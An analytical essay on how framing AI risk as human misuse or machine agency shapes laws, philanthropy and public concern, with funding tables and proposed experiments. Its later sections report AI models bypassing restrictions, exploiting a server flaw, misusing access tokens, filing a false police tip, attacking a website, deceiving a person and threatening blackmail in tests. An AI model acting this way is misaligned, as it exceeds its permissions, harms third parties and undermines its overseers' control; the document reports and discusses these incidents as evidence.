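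California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, also covers both human misuse and machine agency. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident could involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, which is misuse. It could also involve a model evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Whatever the danger, large developers' main duties are to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state.

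Some declarations are much less specific. According to The Next Web, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, 2026. Its title includes both "safety" and "security", and its signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" but set no common limits on risk. Like the 2023 extinction statement, it is general enough for signatories who fear different dangers to support.

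These texts do not by themselves show that warnings about machine agency have persuaded governments. Drafters copy from one another, as they did with the phrase from Bletchley, so several texts may reflect a single decision about wording. It is also easy to add a danger to a list if doing so creates no extra duty. The people who choose the words are often experts and officials who held their views before any campaign, while the politicians who vote for the text may care about only one item on the list, or about something else.

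In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered both weapons of mass destruction and serious crimes by a model acting with little human oversight. Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which named much the same dangers, so the description of the danger can't explain the different outcomes. The duties placed on developers are a more likely explanation. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and would have exposed them to lawsuits over serious harm, while SB 53 relied mainly on transparency.

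Drafts, hearings and votes are better evidence of a frame's influence than the final text. In Idaho, the record shows that the sponsor changed his argument from bias to openness after opponents objected, and that the bill then changed in the same way. Researchers could look for a similar sequence in the history of SB 53 or the EU code. If a clause on loss of control appeared only after legislators heard a warning about it, and survived attempts to remove it, that would be much stronger evidence that the warning led to the clause.

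## What funders respond to

Grants, like laws, depend on a small number of people, some of whom have thought about AI for much longer than the public. Specialist grantmakers study the risk and form their own views. General foundations mostly work on other subjects, such as education or the arts, and come to AI through those. Individual donors range from people who give $20 a month to billionaires. No published experiment appears to test whether any of these groups gives more after reading about misuse than after reading about machine agency, or the reverse. Funders' statements about the danger and records of what they fund are easier to find, but they are weak evidence about framing.

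### Specialists, foundations and individual donors

Most specialist funding comes from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a directory on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists eleven private funders, and its figures for 2025 add up to roughly $550 million, including about $400 million from Coefficient Giving. Many of the figures are estimates, and some money is counted twice because funders also give to one another.

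Coefficient mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It usually finds projects through its own research rather than applications, so applicants' framing has little chance to change which dangers it takes seriously. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, says it took up AI a decade ago, when the subject seemed strange, because its staff thought AI had a small chance of shaping everything and the stakes justified paying attention. By this reasoning, a 1% chance of killing eight billion people is as bad as the certain death of 80 million, whether a person or a machine would be to blame.

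Berger also thinks philanthropy should support causes that have a strong ethical case but would not win a majority vote. A funder with that view has little reason to abandon work on extinction just because voters rank it low, and may see the low ranking as a sign that nobody else will fund it. In November 2025, Coefficient gave $36 million to Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be misaligned. Eight months later, OpenAI brought in Redwood to help analyse the Hugging Face incident. Coefficient therefore made the grant before the incident that made catastrophe believable to Engagious' focus groups.

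Specialist funders emphasize different dangers. According to the bulletin, Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, focuses on misuse prevention, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances, gives mostly to reduce existential risk. Tallinn's priorities include liability laws and off-switches.

General foundations tend to describe the problem differently. In October 2025 ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla, pledged $500 million over five years to an initiative called Humanity AI. They object, in the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*, that a few companies are making decisions about AI while most people have little say. This concern is closer to structural risk than to misuse or machine agency. The foundations plan to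 fund work on democracy, education, culture, labour and security, and their examples under "security" are driverless cars and automated credit decisions.

The initiative's first pooled grants came in May 2026. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists ten grants of $500,000 each to groups such as AI Now and the Pulitzer Center, which supports journalists. Another $3 million went to a project that will bring people together in libraries to discuss how their communities should use AI. None of the grant descriptions mentions autonomous weapons or loss of control.

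Some general foundations fund work on catastrophic risk when it fits a programme they already have. The Packard Foundation, a member of Humanity AI, has given $450,000 over two years to the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where leading scientists discuss how to reduce risks from AI. Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* shows that the 2026 grant came from its budget for democracy, rights and governance. Carnegie Corporation of New York announced seven grants to study how new technologies, including AI, affect the risk of nuclear war in *$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025). For such funders, a link to schools, elections or nuclear weapons may matter more than whether the threat comes from a person or a machine, though a handful of grants can't establish that.

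Small donors supply little of the funding. Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* has accepted gifts from anyone since August 2022 and has granted just over $3.5 million from more than 2,000 donors, an average of about $1,750 each. Longview, which mostly advises rich donors, is now closing it. Its private *Frontier AI Fund* paid out $11.1 million in its first nine months. Even the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns in public, depended on one donor for 99% of its revenue in 2025, according to its *Financial Statements*. A message that moves the average voter may therefore have almost no direct effect on funding.

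Individual donors could soon matter much more. Smith cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. Many of the new donors would be employees of those companies who already know the arguments about misalignment, so experiments on the general public may not predict well how they will give.

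### Stated problems and grants

Large funders seldom choose one frame. Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI* lists "misuse, accidents, loss of control, and other problems" in a single sentence. The Future of Life Institute describes its aim as keeping AI beneficial. Its grant themes have included AI-driven concentration of power, according to its *Grant programs*. Another theme, the subject of *Request for Proposals, Religious Projects Tackling the Challenges*, was the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities.

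The table gives recent figures for these funders and a few others. Coefficient Giving's figure comes from its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) and covers only technical AI safety, which is part of its spending on AI. The European AI & Society Fund's *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* describes grants to groups working on subjects such as healthcare, migration and consumer rights. The British row covers the AI Security Institute's alignment programme.

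| Funder | Stated problem or aim | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Misuse, accidents, loss of control | $157 million for technical AI safety | 2025 |
| Future of Life Institute | Keeping AI beneficial to humanity | $26.7 million in grants on all subjects | 2025 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Shaping how advanced AI develops and how governments regulate it | $11.1 million from one fund | December 2024 to September 2025 |
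| Humanity AI | People's lack of a say over AI | $500 million pledged over five years | October 2025 |
| Humanity AI, pooled fund | The same | $8 million in first grants | May 2026 |
| European AI & Society Fund | Making AI serve the public interest | €2.4 million | 2025 |
| UK AI Security Institute and partners | Making AI do what people intend | £27 million committed | February 2026 |

These amounts can't be added up by frame, because a single grant often addresses several dangers. *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026), by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, reports a $500,000 grant to the nonprofit FAR.AI for tests of whether AI systems manipulate people. FAR.AI had found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence when someone told it to, which is misuse. Founders Pledge also worries about manipulation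 by more autonomous systems in future, and the same tests could help with both dangers.

### The case of autonomous weapons

In its 2022 *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, Founders Pledge argued that donors were neglecting the wider dangers of military AI. It said the largest organizations concentrated on humanitarian harm, while the few researchers who studied strategic risks, such as AI speeding up a crisis between nuclear powers, received even less money. It also argued that the most popular remedy, a treaty banning "killer robots", was not the most achievable one. It recommended research on strategic risks and confidence-building measures, which are modest steps that rivals take to reassure each other.

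An AI-generated abstract of the Effective Altruism Forum version of Ruhl (2022), *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI*, adds that killer robots receive much more media attention and funding. Both texts compare killer robots with other military dangers, not with AI safety as a whole, and neither gives figures.

The campaign against killer robots now has very little money compared with AI safety as a whole. Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025* records income of about 1.2 million Swiss francs, or $1.5 million, between August and December 2025, when its new Swiss association began operating. At that rate, its annual income would be under $4 million, less than 1% of what the eleven private AI funders gave. Redwood's single grant was more than 20 times the campaign's income for those five months. Members such as Amnesty International have their own budgets, so total spending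 on the cause is higher, but probably not by enough to match AI safety funding.

The campaign also has few large sources of money. Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2024* (2025) shows that most of its funding came through one Swiss foundation, and that it passed $232,280 on to its members in small grants in the year to March 2025.

The comparison within military AI is harder to check. Carnegie's $3.2 million call about equals the campaign's income for a year, but it also covers technologies other than AI. In Founders Pledge's *What happens when war gets automated?*, Matt Lerner reports that the charity funded talks between American and Chinese experts before Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control nuclear launches. So strategic risks now have some funding, though perhaps not much. Founders Pledge announced five grants for its work on advanced AI in the first half of 2026,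 and none concerned autonomous weapons.

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute had already complained that people worried about catastrophe were overlooking autonomous weapons. *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care* (Aguirre, 2020) gives three reasons to work on the issue. Cooperating on these weapons could give governments practice for the kind of cooperation they will need for AGI, small lethal drones could become weapons of mass destruction, and automated forces could make a nuclear war more likely.

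Aguirre's estimate for drones starts with a manufacturing cost of $100 each. If half of them fail, the cost per death is $200, which he doubles to allow for delivery. At $400 per death, enough drones to kill 100,000 people would cost $40 million and might fit in a shipping container. Lerner reports a figure close to Aguirre's, saying that Ukrainian drones can now kill a Russian soldier for around $1,000. But a low cost per death doesn't show that drones meet Aguirre's definition of a weapon of mass destruction, which is one that lets a single person kill many people with little support. If each drone needs its own pilot, one person can't send thousands of them at once.

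*Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* concludes that drone swarms alone are unlikely to be an existential risk. It also sets out conditions under which they could become a global catastrophic risk, including drones that cost less than $1 each and defences that lag behind.

The argument about nuclear war doesn't need such cheap drones. Suppose *N* soldiers would die in a conventional war, and a nuclear war would kill *M* people. If the chance of escalation is *p* with human soldiers and *q* with autonomous weapons replacing them, then:

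expected deaths with soldiers = *N* + *pM*

expected deaths with autonomous weapons = *qM*

The weapons cause more deaths than they prevent if (*q* − *p*) × *M* is greater than *N*. With 50,000 soldiers and a billion nuclear deaths, this happens if they raise the chance of nuclear war by just over one in 20,000. Aguirre's case therefore depends on whether they raise it at all. He argues that they would, because opposing weapons would respond to each other unpredictably and too fast for people to intervene. This is plausible, but it is an assumption in the arithmetic.

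Aguirre was right that specialists gave autonomous weapons little money, and they still do. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) also complained, in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, that the issue received little attention compared with superintelligent AI. Whether specialists were wrong depends partly on whether the proposed remedy would work. One reader of *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk* objected that the Future of Life Institute treated the need for legislation as obvious without showing that it would work. Founders Pledge accepted the danger but advised donors against focusing on a ban. The campaign's small budget may reflect doubts about a treaty, so it is not good evidence that specialists respond badly to warnings about weapons.

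### Why grant totals can't isolate a framing effect

Coefficient's grants for technical AI safety, a field that includes the study of misalignment, rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Warnings about machines with unintended goals can't by themselves explain this one-year increase, because Coefficient had heard and largely accepted them long before 2024.

Berger gives a different explanation. He says better AI systems had made safety experiments more useful, and the main obstacle was now a shortage of money and talent rather than of good research ideas. His staff published a detailed call for proposals and approved grants faster. Berger had doubted that AI risk was as important as his colleagues thought. He writes that he kept half-expecting progress to slow, and each year it didn't, he thought it more likely that fast progress would continue. That progress also makes warnings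 about machine agency more common and believable, so funding and use of the machine-agency frame could increase together even if the frame had no effect on funding.

Funders' wealth also affects how much they give. In 2026 Coefficient raised its planned support for charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for cost-effective ways to help people in poor countries, from $175 million to $1 billion. EA Funds, which manages donation funds, notes that Coefficient called this a one-off surge and cited the growth it expected in future funding. The money supports malaria and other health programmes, so the framing of AI risk doesn't explain the increase. If AI grants had risen by the same proportion that year, growth in available funding would be a better first guess than a framing effect.

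Applicants also adapt to funders. A laboratory that wants $500,000 to test whether chatbots manipulate people could tell a specialist funder that the tests would help prevent loss of control, and tell a member of Humanity AI that they would help protect elections. Competition gives applicants reason to do this. The European AI & Society Fund received 325 proposals in 2025, and *Humanity AI's First $18M* (Cummings, 2026), a post on a blog for grant seekers, already treats the coalition's first awards as a guide to the field. Counting grants by the words in their descriptions could therefore show one frame becoming more common even if the research stayed the same.

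Funding also affects which frames people hear. The Future of Life Institute spent $5.8 million on marketing and communications in 2025, more than it spent on staff. Founders Pledge gave $100,000 to a British think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, for polling and publicity to defend the country's work on AI safety. If a researcher found that funding rises when a frame becomes popular, they would need to rule out that the funding had made it popular.

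### Experiments on giving

The closest published experiments are in Rethink Priorities' *Testing framings of EA and longtermism*, which tested names for several related causes. People consistently liked "longtermism", the view that protecting the distant future is a moral priority, less than the alternatives, and they liked "global catastrophic risk reduction" relatively well. This suggests that a charity working on AI catastrophe might do better to mention catastrophe than the distant future. But people who like a name won't necessarily give money, and neither name attributes the danger to people or machines.

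Rethink Priorities has also tested donation appeals, though for farmed animals. *Should farmed animal donation appeals de-emphasize diet change?* surveyed about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025. Respondents were randomly shown no message, a simple appeal, or an appeal that added that they didn't have to change what they ate. They found the simple appeal slightly more compelling than the other. Both appeals made donating seem somewhat more effective, but neither reliably led more people to take even the small step of requesting more information, much as beliefs changed without reliably changing actions in the climate experiment.

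*Increasing the effectiveness of charitable giving with AI-generated persuasion* reports another experiment, in which 1,949 Americans divided $1 of real money between their favourite charity and the Against Malaria Foundation. They then talked with an AI system that argued for the malaria charity, saw a fixed message with the same aim, or had an unrelated conversation. Afterwards, they divided the money again.

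Researchers could adapt this method to compare misuse with machine agency. Participants would divide $1 between their favourite charity and a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, then read one of three randomly assigned texts and divide the dollar again. In the misuse text, terrorists use AI to design a virus that kills 50 million people. In the agency text, an AI system releases the same virus while pursuing a goal nobody gave it. The third text would only describe the testing group's work, to show whether either warning raises more money than no warning. The group and its planned use of the money would have to be the same in all three texts. Otherwise, people might give more after the misuse text because they preferred a biosecurity group to an alignment laboratory.

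Such an experiment would be manageable in size. Suppose donations have a standard deviation of 35 cents and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a 5-cent difference between two texts. They would need about 770 people per text, or about 390 if each person's first division has a correlation of 0.7 with the second and the researchers adjust for it. A charity could then repeat the comparison in letters to its supporters, but it would need tens of thousands of recipients for each version, far more than the 2,000 or so donors to Longview's public fund.

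Specialists and foundation staff need a different test because there are so few of them. The funder bulletin lists a little over 100 full-time staff at the eleven funders it covers. Researchers could ask grant reviewers to score ten proposals on subjects that can be described truthfully in either frame, such as computer security for AI models. Half of each reviewer's proposals, chosen at random, would open with a paragraph about misuse, and the other half with one about machine agency. Each proposal's methods, staff and budget would be the same under either opening. The foundation would make its real decisions from the original applications.

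With 60 reviewers and scores that typically vary by 2 points out of 10, this test could reliably detect a difference of about half a point. Researchers should run it separately with specialists and general foundations, since tailoring a proposal may help much more with one group than the other. The test would still not cover a very rich person's first decision to give a large sum to work on AI risk, and a few such decisions account for most of the money.

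## The costs of overstating and understating the threat

A warning that wins votes or grants can still do harm if it misleads people about the danger. Speakers overstate the threat when they make it sound more likely, closer or more severe than the evidence supports, and understate it when they do the opposite or leave out one danger. People argue about the harm from these errors far more often than they measure it.

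### What accuracy requires at the end of 2026

On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. Its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), is about "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that direct AI agents to search a network for weaknesses and break in. Security teams originally used these programs to test their own defences. Attackers now combine them with cheap open models, or with commercial models they buy access to from illegal resellers, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

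The frameworks make attackers faster, more thorough and more persistent, but the NCSC had not seen them exploit any new kind of weakness. It thought ordinary good practice would prevent nearly every attack it had seen. The American cybersecurity agency, CISA, also reported numerous incidents at government agencies and critical infrastructure organizations, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026). Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems explains there that familiar methods can still be a serious problem. Skilled human attackers were scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, but cheap agents can examine every small organization's forgotten websites and old software just as closely.

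The UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects AI-assisted attacks on British infrastructure by 2028, mostly through existing methods on a larger scale, according to its annual review, described in Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*. This is good evidence for the misuse frame, since people choose the targets and AI helps them do more damage. It is much weaker evidence about existential catastrophe, which would be far worse than power cuts and empty supermarket shelves, even though those could kill people.

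A test by Britain's AI Security Institute gives more reason to worry about what comes next. In April 2026 the institute tested Claude on a small, weakly defended simulated network. By December, two OpenAI models had broken into a much harder one in every completed run, though the institute had not planted a way in. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. The NCSC's Peter Haigh warned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization or evade a capable security team.

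Anthropic's report of October 9, 2026, concerns machine agency. During tests and internal use, Claude took actions on real websites that nobody intended. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) explains that most of the behaviour was what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot finish a task as given. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several cases. When a university's public analysis tool returned an error, one Claude model found a flaw in the university's server and used it to run commands and complete the calculation. Another model used access tokens from a local government's property map to reach data that normally costs money.

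The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had told to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 it filled in a Philadelphia police form about an unsolved homicide, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. Anthropic's instructions prohibited several actions, such as logging in and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. After reading the transcript, the company thought Claude had been producing example content rather than trying to deceive anyone. The police website marked the tip as spam. Anthropic found it on September 28 and told the police on October 7, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

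These cases support part of the agency frame. Anthropic wanted Claude to respect restrictions, so a model that gets around them is misaligned even when it is trying to finish its assigned task. But the cases show no sign of a model seeking power or trying to survive, and the false tip looks more like carelessness than a plan.

Earlier incidents were more serious, and they would be easy to overstate or understate. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* explains that Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake connected it to the real internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and another attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. People had connected Claude to the internet by mistake, so a headline announcing that it had escaped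 would be false. But blaming only the mistake would understate the threat, because Anthropic found that Claude had tended to disregard evidence that it was on the real internet and had been willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task.

Anthropic said the cases in its October report had "minimal real-world impact" but warned that the same behaviours could do far more damage as models become more powerful, according to Reporter.gr's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek news report. An accurate speaker can say that people already use AI to attack computer networks, and that AI systems sometimes break restrictions when nobody has asked them to. The speaker should present the chance of either problem growing into a catastrophe as a forecast. The NCSC treats both dangers as real. UKTN's *NCSC concerned over ‘unsanctioned actions’ of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that in August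 the agency's chief technology officer called the models' own actions a "serious reminder" of the risks.

### The distraction argument

Critics most often accuse people who warn about AI takeover of distracting from harms that AI already causes. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 *Nature* editorial that called stories about existential risk fearmongering and asked for serious discussion of "actual risks" instead. A House of Lords committee also said that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from nearer problems such as cyberattacks and disinformation, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee did not rule out catastrophe, but thought it less likely.

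The argument runs as follows:

1. People have a limited amount of attention to give to the dangers of AI.
2. Stories about AI taking over make them more concerned about existential risk.
3. That extra concern takes up attention they would have given to present harms.
4. So their concern about present harms falls.

Premise 1 is true of some kinds of attention. For example, a voter who can name only two top issues has to leave out the rest. But concern isn't limited in this way. Someone who reads that a company can't control its most advanced system may also become more suspicious of that company's hiring software. In that case, premise 3 would be false.

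Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the argument in three experiments with 10,800 people. They registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five news headlines with short opening texts about AI's existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results.

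Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. The table shows how much the existential headlines changed these ratings. The p-values are adjusted for the number of tests because Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, and with that many, some apparent effects will arise by chance.

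| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
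| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Premise 2 holds, though the effect is only about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The conclusion doesn't hold, because concern about immediate harms rose slightly in February and showed no clear change after that on most measures. People also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read.

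Only the May result for impact suggests distraction, and it narrowly missed the usual standard for significance. The larger June experiment did not repeat it. The June figure has a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so it is consistent with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale to a rise of 0.4. One set of takeover headlines therefore seems to distract readers little, if at all.

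Hoes and Gilardi's existential headlines were about AI escaping human control, which is close to the agency frame. Their examples of immediate harm include deepfake pornography and misinformation, which people cause. The experiments therefore suggest that a takeover story need not make readers forget about misuse. However, the experiments can't show which frame is more persuasive, because the two sets of headlines had very different stakes.

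Participants also answered right after reading five headlines, whereas real news coverage lasts for years. The distraction hypothesis concerns only whether talk of long-term risks draws attention away from present ones. Some people who fear extinction make the opposite complaint, that disputes about bias have made officials hostile to anything called AI "safety". Hoes is suitably cautious in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

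Newspapers and legislatures may have to choose which dangers get their attention, whereas a survey respondent can rate every danger nine out of ten. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether distraction affects agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

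Even an institution's attention isn't completely fixed. Suppose a parliamentary committee planned ten days of hearings on AI, all about present harms. Warnings of extinction might persuade it to give four of those days to existential risk, leaving six for present harms. But they might instead persuade it to hold twenty days and spend eight on existential risk, leaving twelve for present harms, two more than planned. Researchers could check which happens by counting hearings, parliamentary questions and articles on each subject before and after a widely reported warning.

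*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the argument that talk of existential risk draws investment into AI and makes technology executives more prominent. It replies that ChatGPT probably caused both the investment and the concern. It accepts that executives could distract from current harms by opposing regulation while promoting self-regulation. A warning could also distract from those harms if it is very abstract, concerns only systems that don't yet exist, and explicitly plays down current harms, which speakers can easily avoid doing.

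The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a prominent sceptic about AI catastrophe, said in 2025 that he had been wrong about distraction. He thought the fear had not come true among advocacy groups either. In his view, groups concerned with ethics and groups concerned with catastrophe had often benefited from each other's work since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, although they seldom wanted to cooperate. This is an informed impression, not a measurement, but he had no obvious reason to favour it.

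The British government's decision to drop bias from the AI Security Institute's work may be a case of institutional distraction, but if any frame led to that decision, it was the misuse frame.

### Credibility and fatalism

Failed warnings might make people ignore later ones. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, fearing that people would use it to produce deceptive text. Many people mocked its caution, and it released the model nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. Four years later, a majority of Americans still agreed that extinction from AI should be a global priority. Warnings about misuse can fail too, then, but this one case can't show how much credibility they lose when they do. Nobody seems to have measured whether people who heard a failed AI warning believed the next one.

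People may think a reasonable warning was wrong because the catastrophe didn't happen. If a speaker correctly says that a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening within five years, it won't happen nine times out of ten. Listeners who remember only "AI could kill us by 2031" will then think the speaker was wrong. Giving a probability, and saying what evidence would change it, makes this misunderstanding less likely but doesn't rule it out. Leaving out dates and likelihoods doesn't solve the problem either, because listeners have good reason to distrust a warning that can't be proved wrong.

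Some worry that people who expect doom will become fatalistic and see no point in acting. The evidence is indirect. Johanna's frightening article raised support for a pause the most, which is evidence against the idea that fear generally causes fatalism. In the climate experiment, provoking negative emotion appeared to reduce tree planting, which is weak evidence for it.

A quarter of voters in the poll thought extinction likely but did not put AI among their top two issues. Fatalism could explain this, but the result is equally consistent with people giving an alarming answer that they don't fully believe. Asking whether anyone could still prevent extinction would help to separate these explanations.

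The agency frame is probably more likely than the misuse frame to make listeners fatalistic, though this is conjecture. Listeners know that police and armies sometimes stop people, but a speaker can describe a superhuman machine as unstoppable. Speakers can give listeners something to support by explaining that no such machine exists yet and that governments could still prevent companies from building one.

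### Publicity and extreme reactions

Critics also suspect that warnings are free advertising, since a company that calls its product dangerous is also calling it powerful. When Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had caused cybersecurity incidents, some commentators wondered whether the disclosures were a publicity stunt, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The suspicion has some basis, since Anthropic gained customers during its dispute with the Pentagon, and in the nine-country survey, people who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive of military AI.

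But disclosure can bring criticism and new requirements that a publicity stunt would avoid. Philadelphia police called Anthropic's two-month delay "unacceptable". Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the White House responded by requiring AI companies to notify affected parties and deal with security incidents. A company could face these consequences and still impress some customers, so even an honest disclosure could work as publicity. No study here measures whether warnings increase sales or investment.

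A speaker's commercial motive is a reason to look for other sources rather than to reject the claim. Days after the companies' disclosures, the AI Security Institute, which sells no AI models, reported that an agent had deceived a real person without being prompted to. It was the most severe deception of this kind the institute had seen. Its testers had turned off some cybersecurity safeguards, which may have contributed to the agents' behaviour. Campaigners who want to avoid advertising a company can cite evidence like this instead of its executives, and the dial tests suggest they would lose little.

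Warnings about extinction might also provoke extreme reactions, such as violence against researchers. A person who is certain that a laboratory will kill everyone may conclude that anything is justified to stop it. Such reactions are hard to study because very few people would have them. If a warning reached ten million people and led one in a million to consider violence, that would be ten people, which is enough to matter, but an experiment with 10,800 participants would have only about a 1% chance of including one of them. It is therefore not reassuring when surveys find no such reactions, and a public figure with a large audience has reason to reject violence explicitly.

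The misuse frame can also cause dangerous reactions. Many people accept automated weapons once rivals have them, so a government that overstates a rival's progress could help start the arms race it fears, even with only ordinary voter support and budgets.

Stories about machines taking over may also affect how AI models behave. In tests, Claude sometimes threatened to blackmail people. Anthropic believes the behaviour came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in preserving itself, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. The company says it has completely removed the behaviour from newer models.

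If Anthropic is right, people who write stories about AI takeover have helped to cause a small version of what they fear. But Anthropic is explaining a failure of its own product, and its explanation shifts some of the blame to people who did not build it. Developers choose what text to train a model on and how to train it afterwards, so they can address the problem without anyone else having to stop writing about takeover. The episode also gives the agency frame some support, because Anthropic's engineers did not intend to produce a model that blackmails people.

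### What a misuse-only account leaves out

A speaker who mentions only misuse suggests that AI is safe in trustworthy hands. The incidents in Anthropic's October report are a counterexample. Anthropic's own staff were running the models, and none of them wanted to send the police a false tip or break into a university's server. The harm was small, but restricting powerful AI to responsible companies, the remedy that the misuse frame most readily suggests, would not have prevented it.

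Leaving out misuse would be just as misleading. Against the new attacks, the NCSC mostly recommends ordinary security work, such as removing forgotten access keys and protecting the connections through which programs exchange data. An organization that thinks of AI risk as a future machine with goals of its own might neglect that work now.

Misuse-only messages might also leave misalignment research without money, though the evidence for this is thin. Britain's AI Security Institute kept funding alignment research after its public description moved towards misuse, and the largest specialist funders reached their views through their own research. The danger is greater for public budgets that depend on legislators who have heard only about misuse. A legislator who believes that terrorists are the whole problem has no reason to defend an alignment programme when a finance ministry wants to cut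 it. This prediction is reasonable, but no documented case here confirms it.

The costs of exaggerating and of playing down a danger can be compared with simple arithmetic. Suppose a catastrophe would cost *H* and has a probability *p*, and a rule would remove a fraction *r* of that probability. Then:

expected benefit of the rule = *p* × *r* × *H*

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $2 trillion and a rule would cut its probability by a fifth. If the true probability is 8%, the rule is worth $32 billion. A legislator who believes a speaker's estimate of 1% would value the rule at only $4 billion and reject it at a cost of $20 billion, giving up an expected net gain of $12 billion. If the speaker says 50%, the legislator would value the rule at $200 billion and accept it at a cost of $100 billion, for an expected net loss of $68 billion.

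For extinction, *H* is so large that even a small probability justifies expensive precautions, so an honest estimate of 5% is enough to make the case for them. Some people still think a little exaggeration is forgivable, because with so much at stake understatement looks like the worse mistake. They are tempted to exaggerate mainly because listeners don't calculate in this way and may treat 5% as nothing. But listeners who discover that campaigners inflate their figures will start to discount those figures, which gives the next campaigner a reason to inflate further.

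Honesty matters apart from its consequences. Suppose a researcher thinks the most likely catastrophe involves an advanced AI system that nobody can control, but she tells a senator only about terrorists who might use AI to make a virus. Everything she says is true, and she does worry about terrorists, but she knows the senator will reasonably assume they are her main concern. He may then support background checks on users and believe he has dealt with the danger that worries her most. If he later reads her real opinion in an interview, he may wonder what else she left out.

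Speakers have to choose what to discuss, and a biosecurity expert who discusses only biosecurity deceives nobody. A useful test is whether the listener would feel misled on learning the speaker's full view. The senator would feel misled, because he had asked what the greatest danger was, or at least thought she was telling him.

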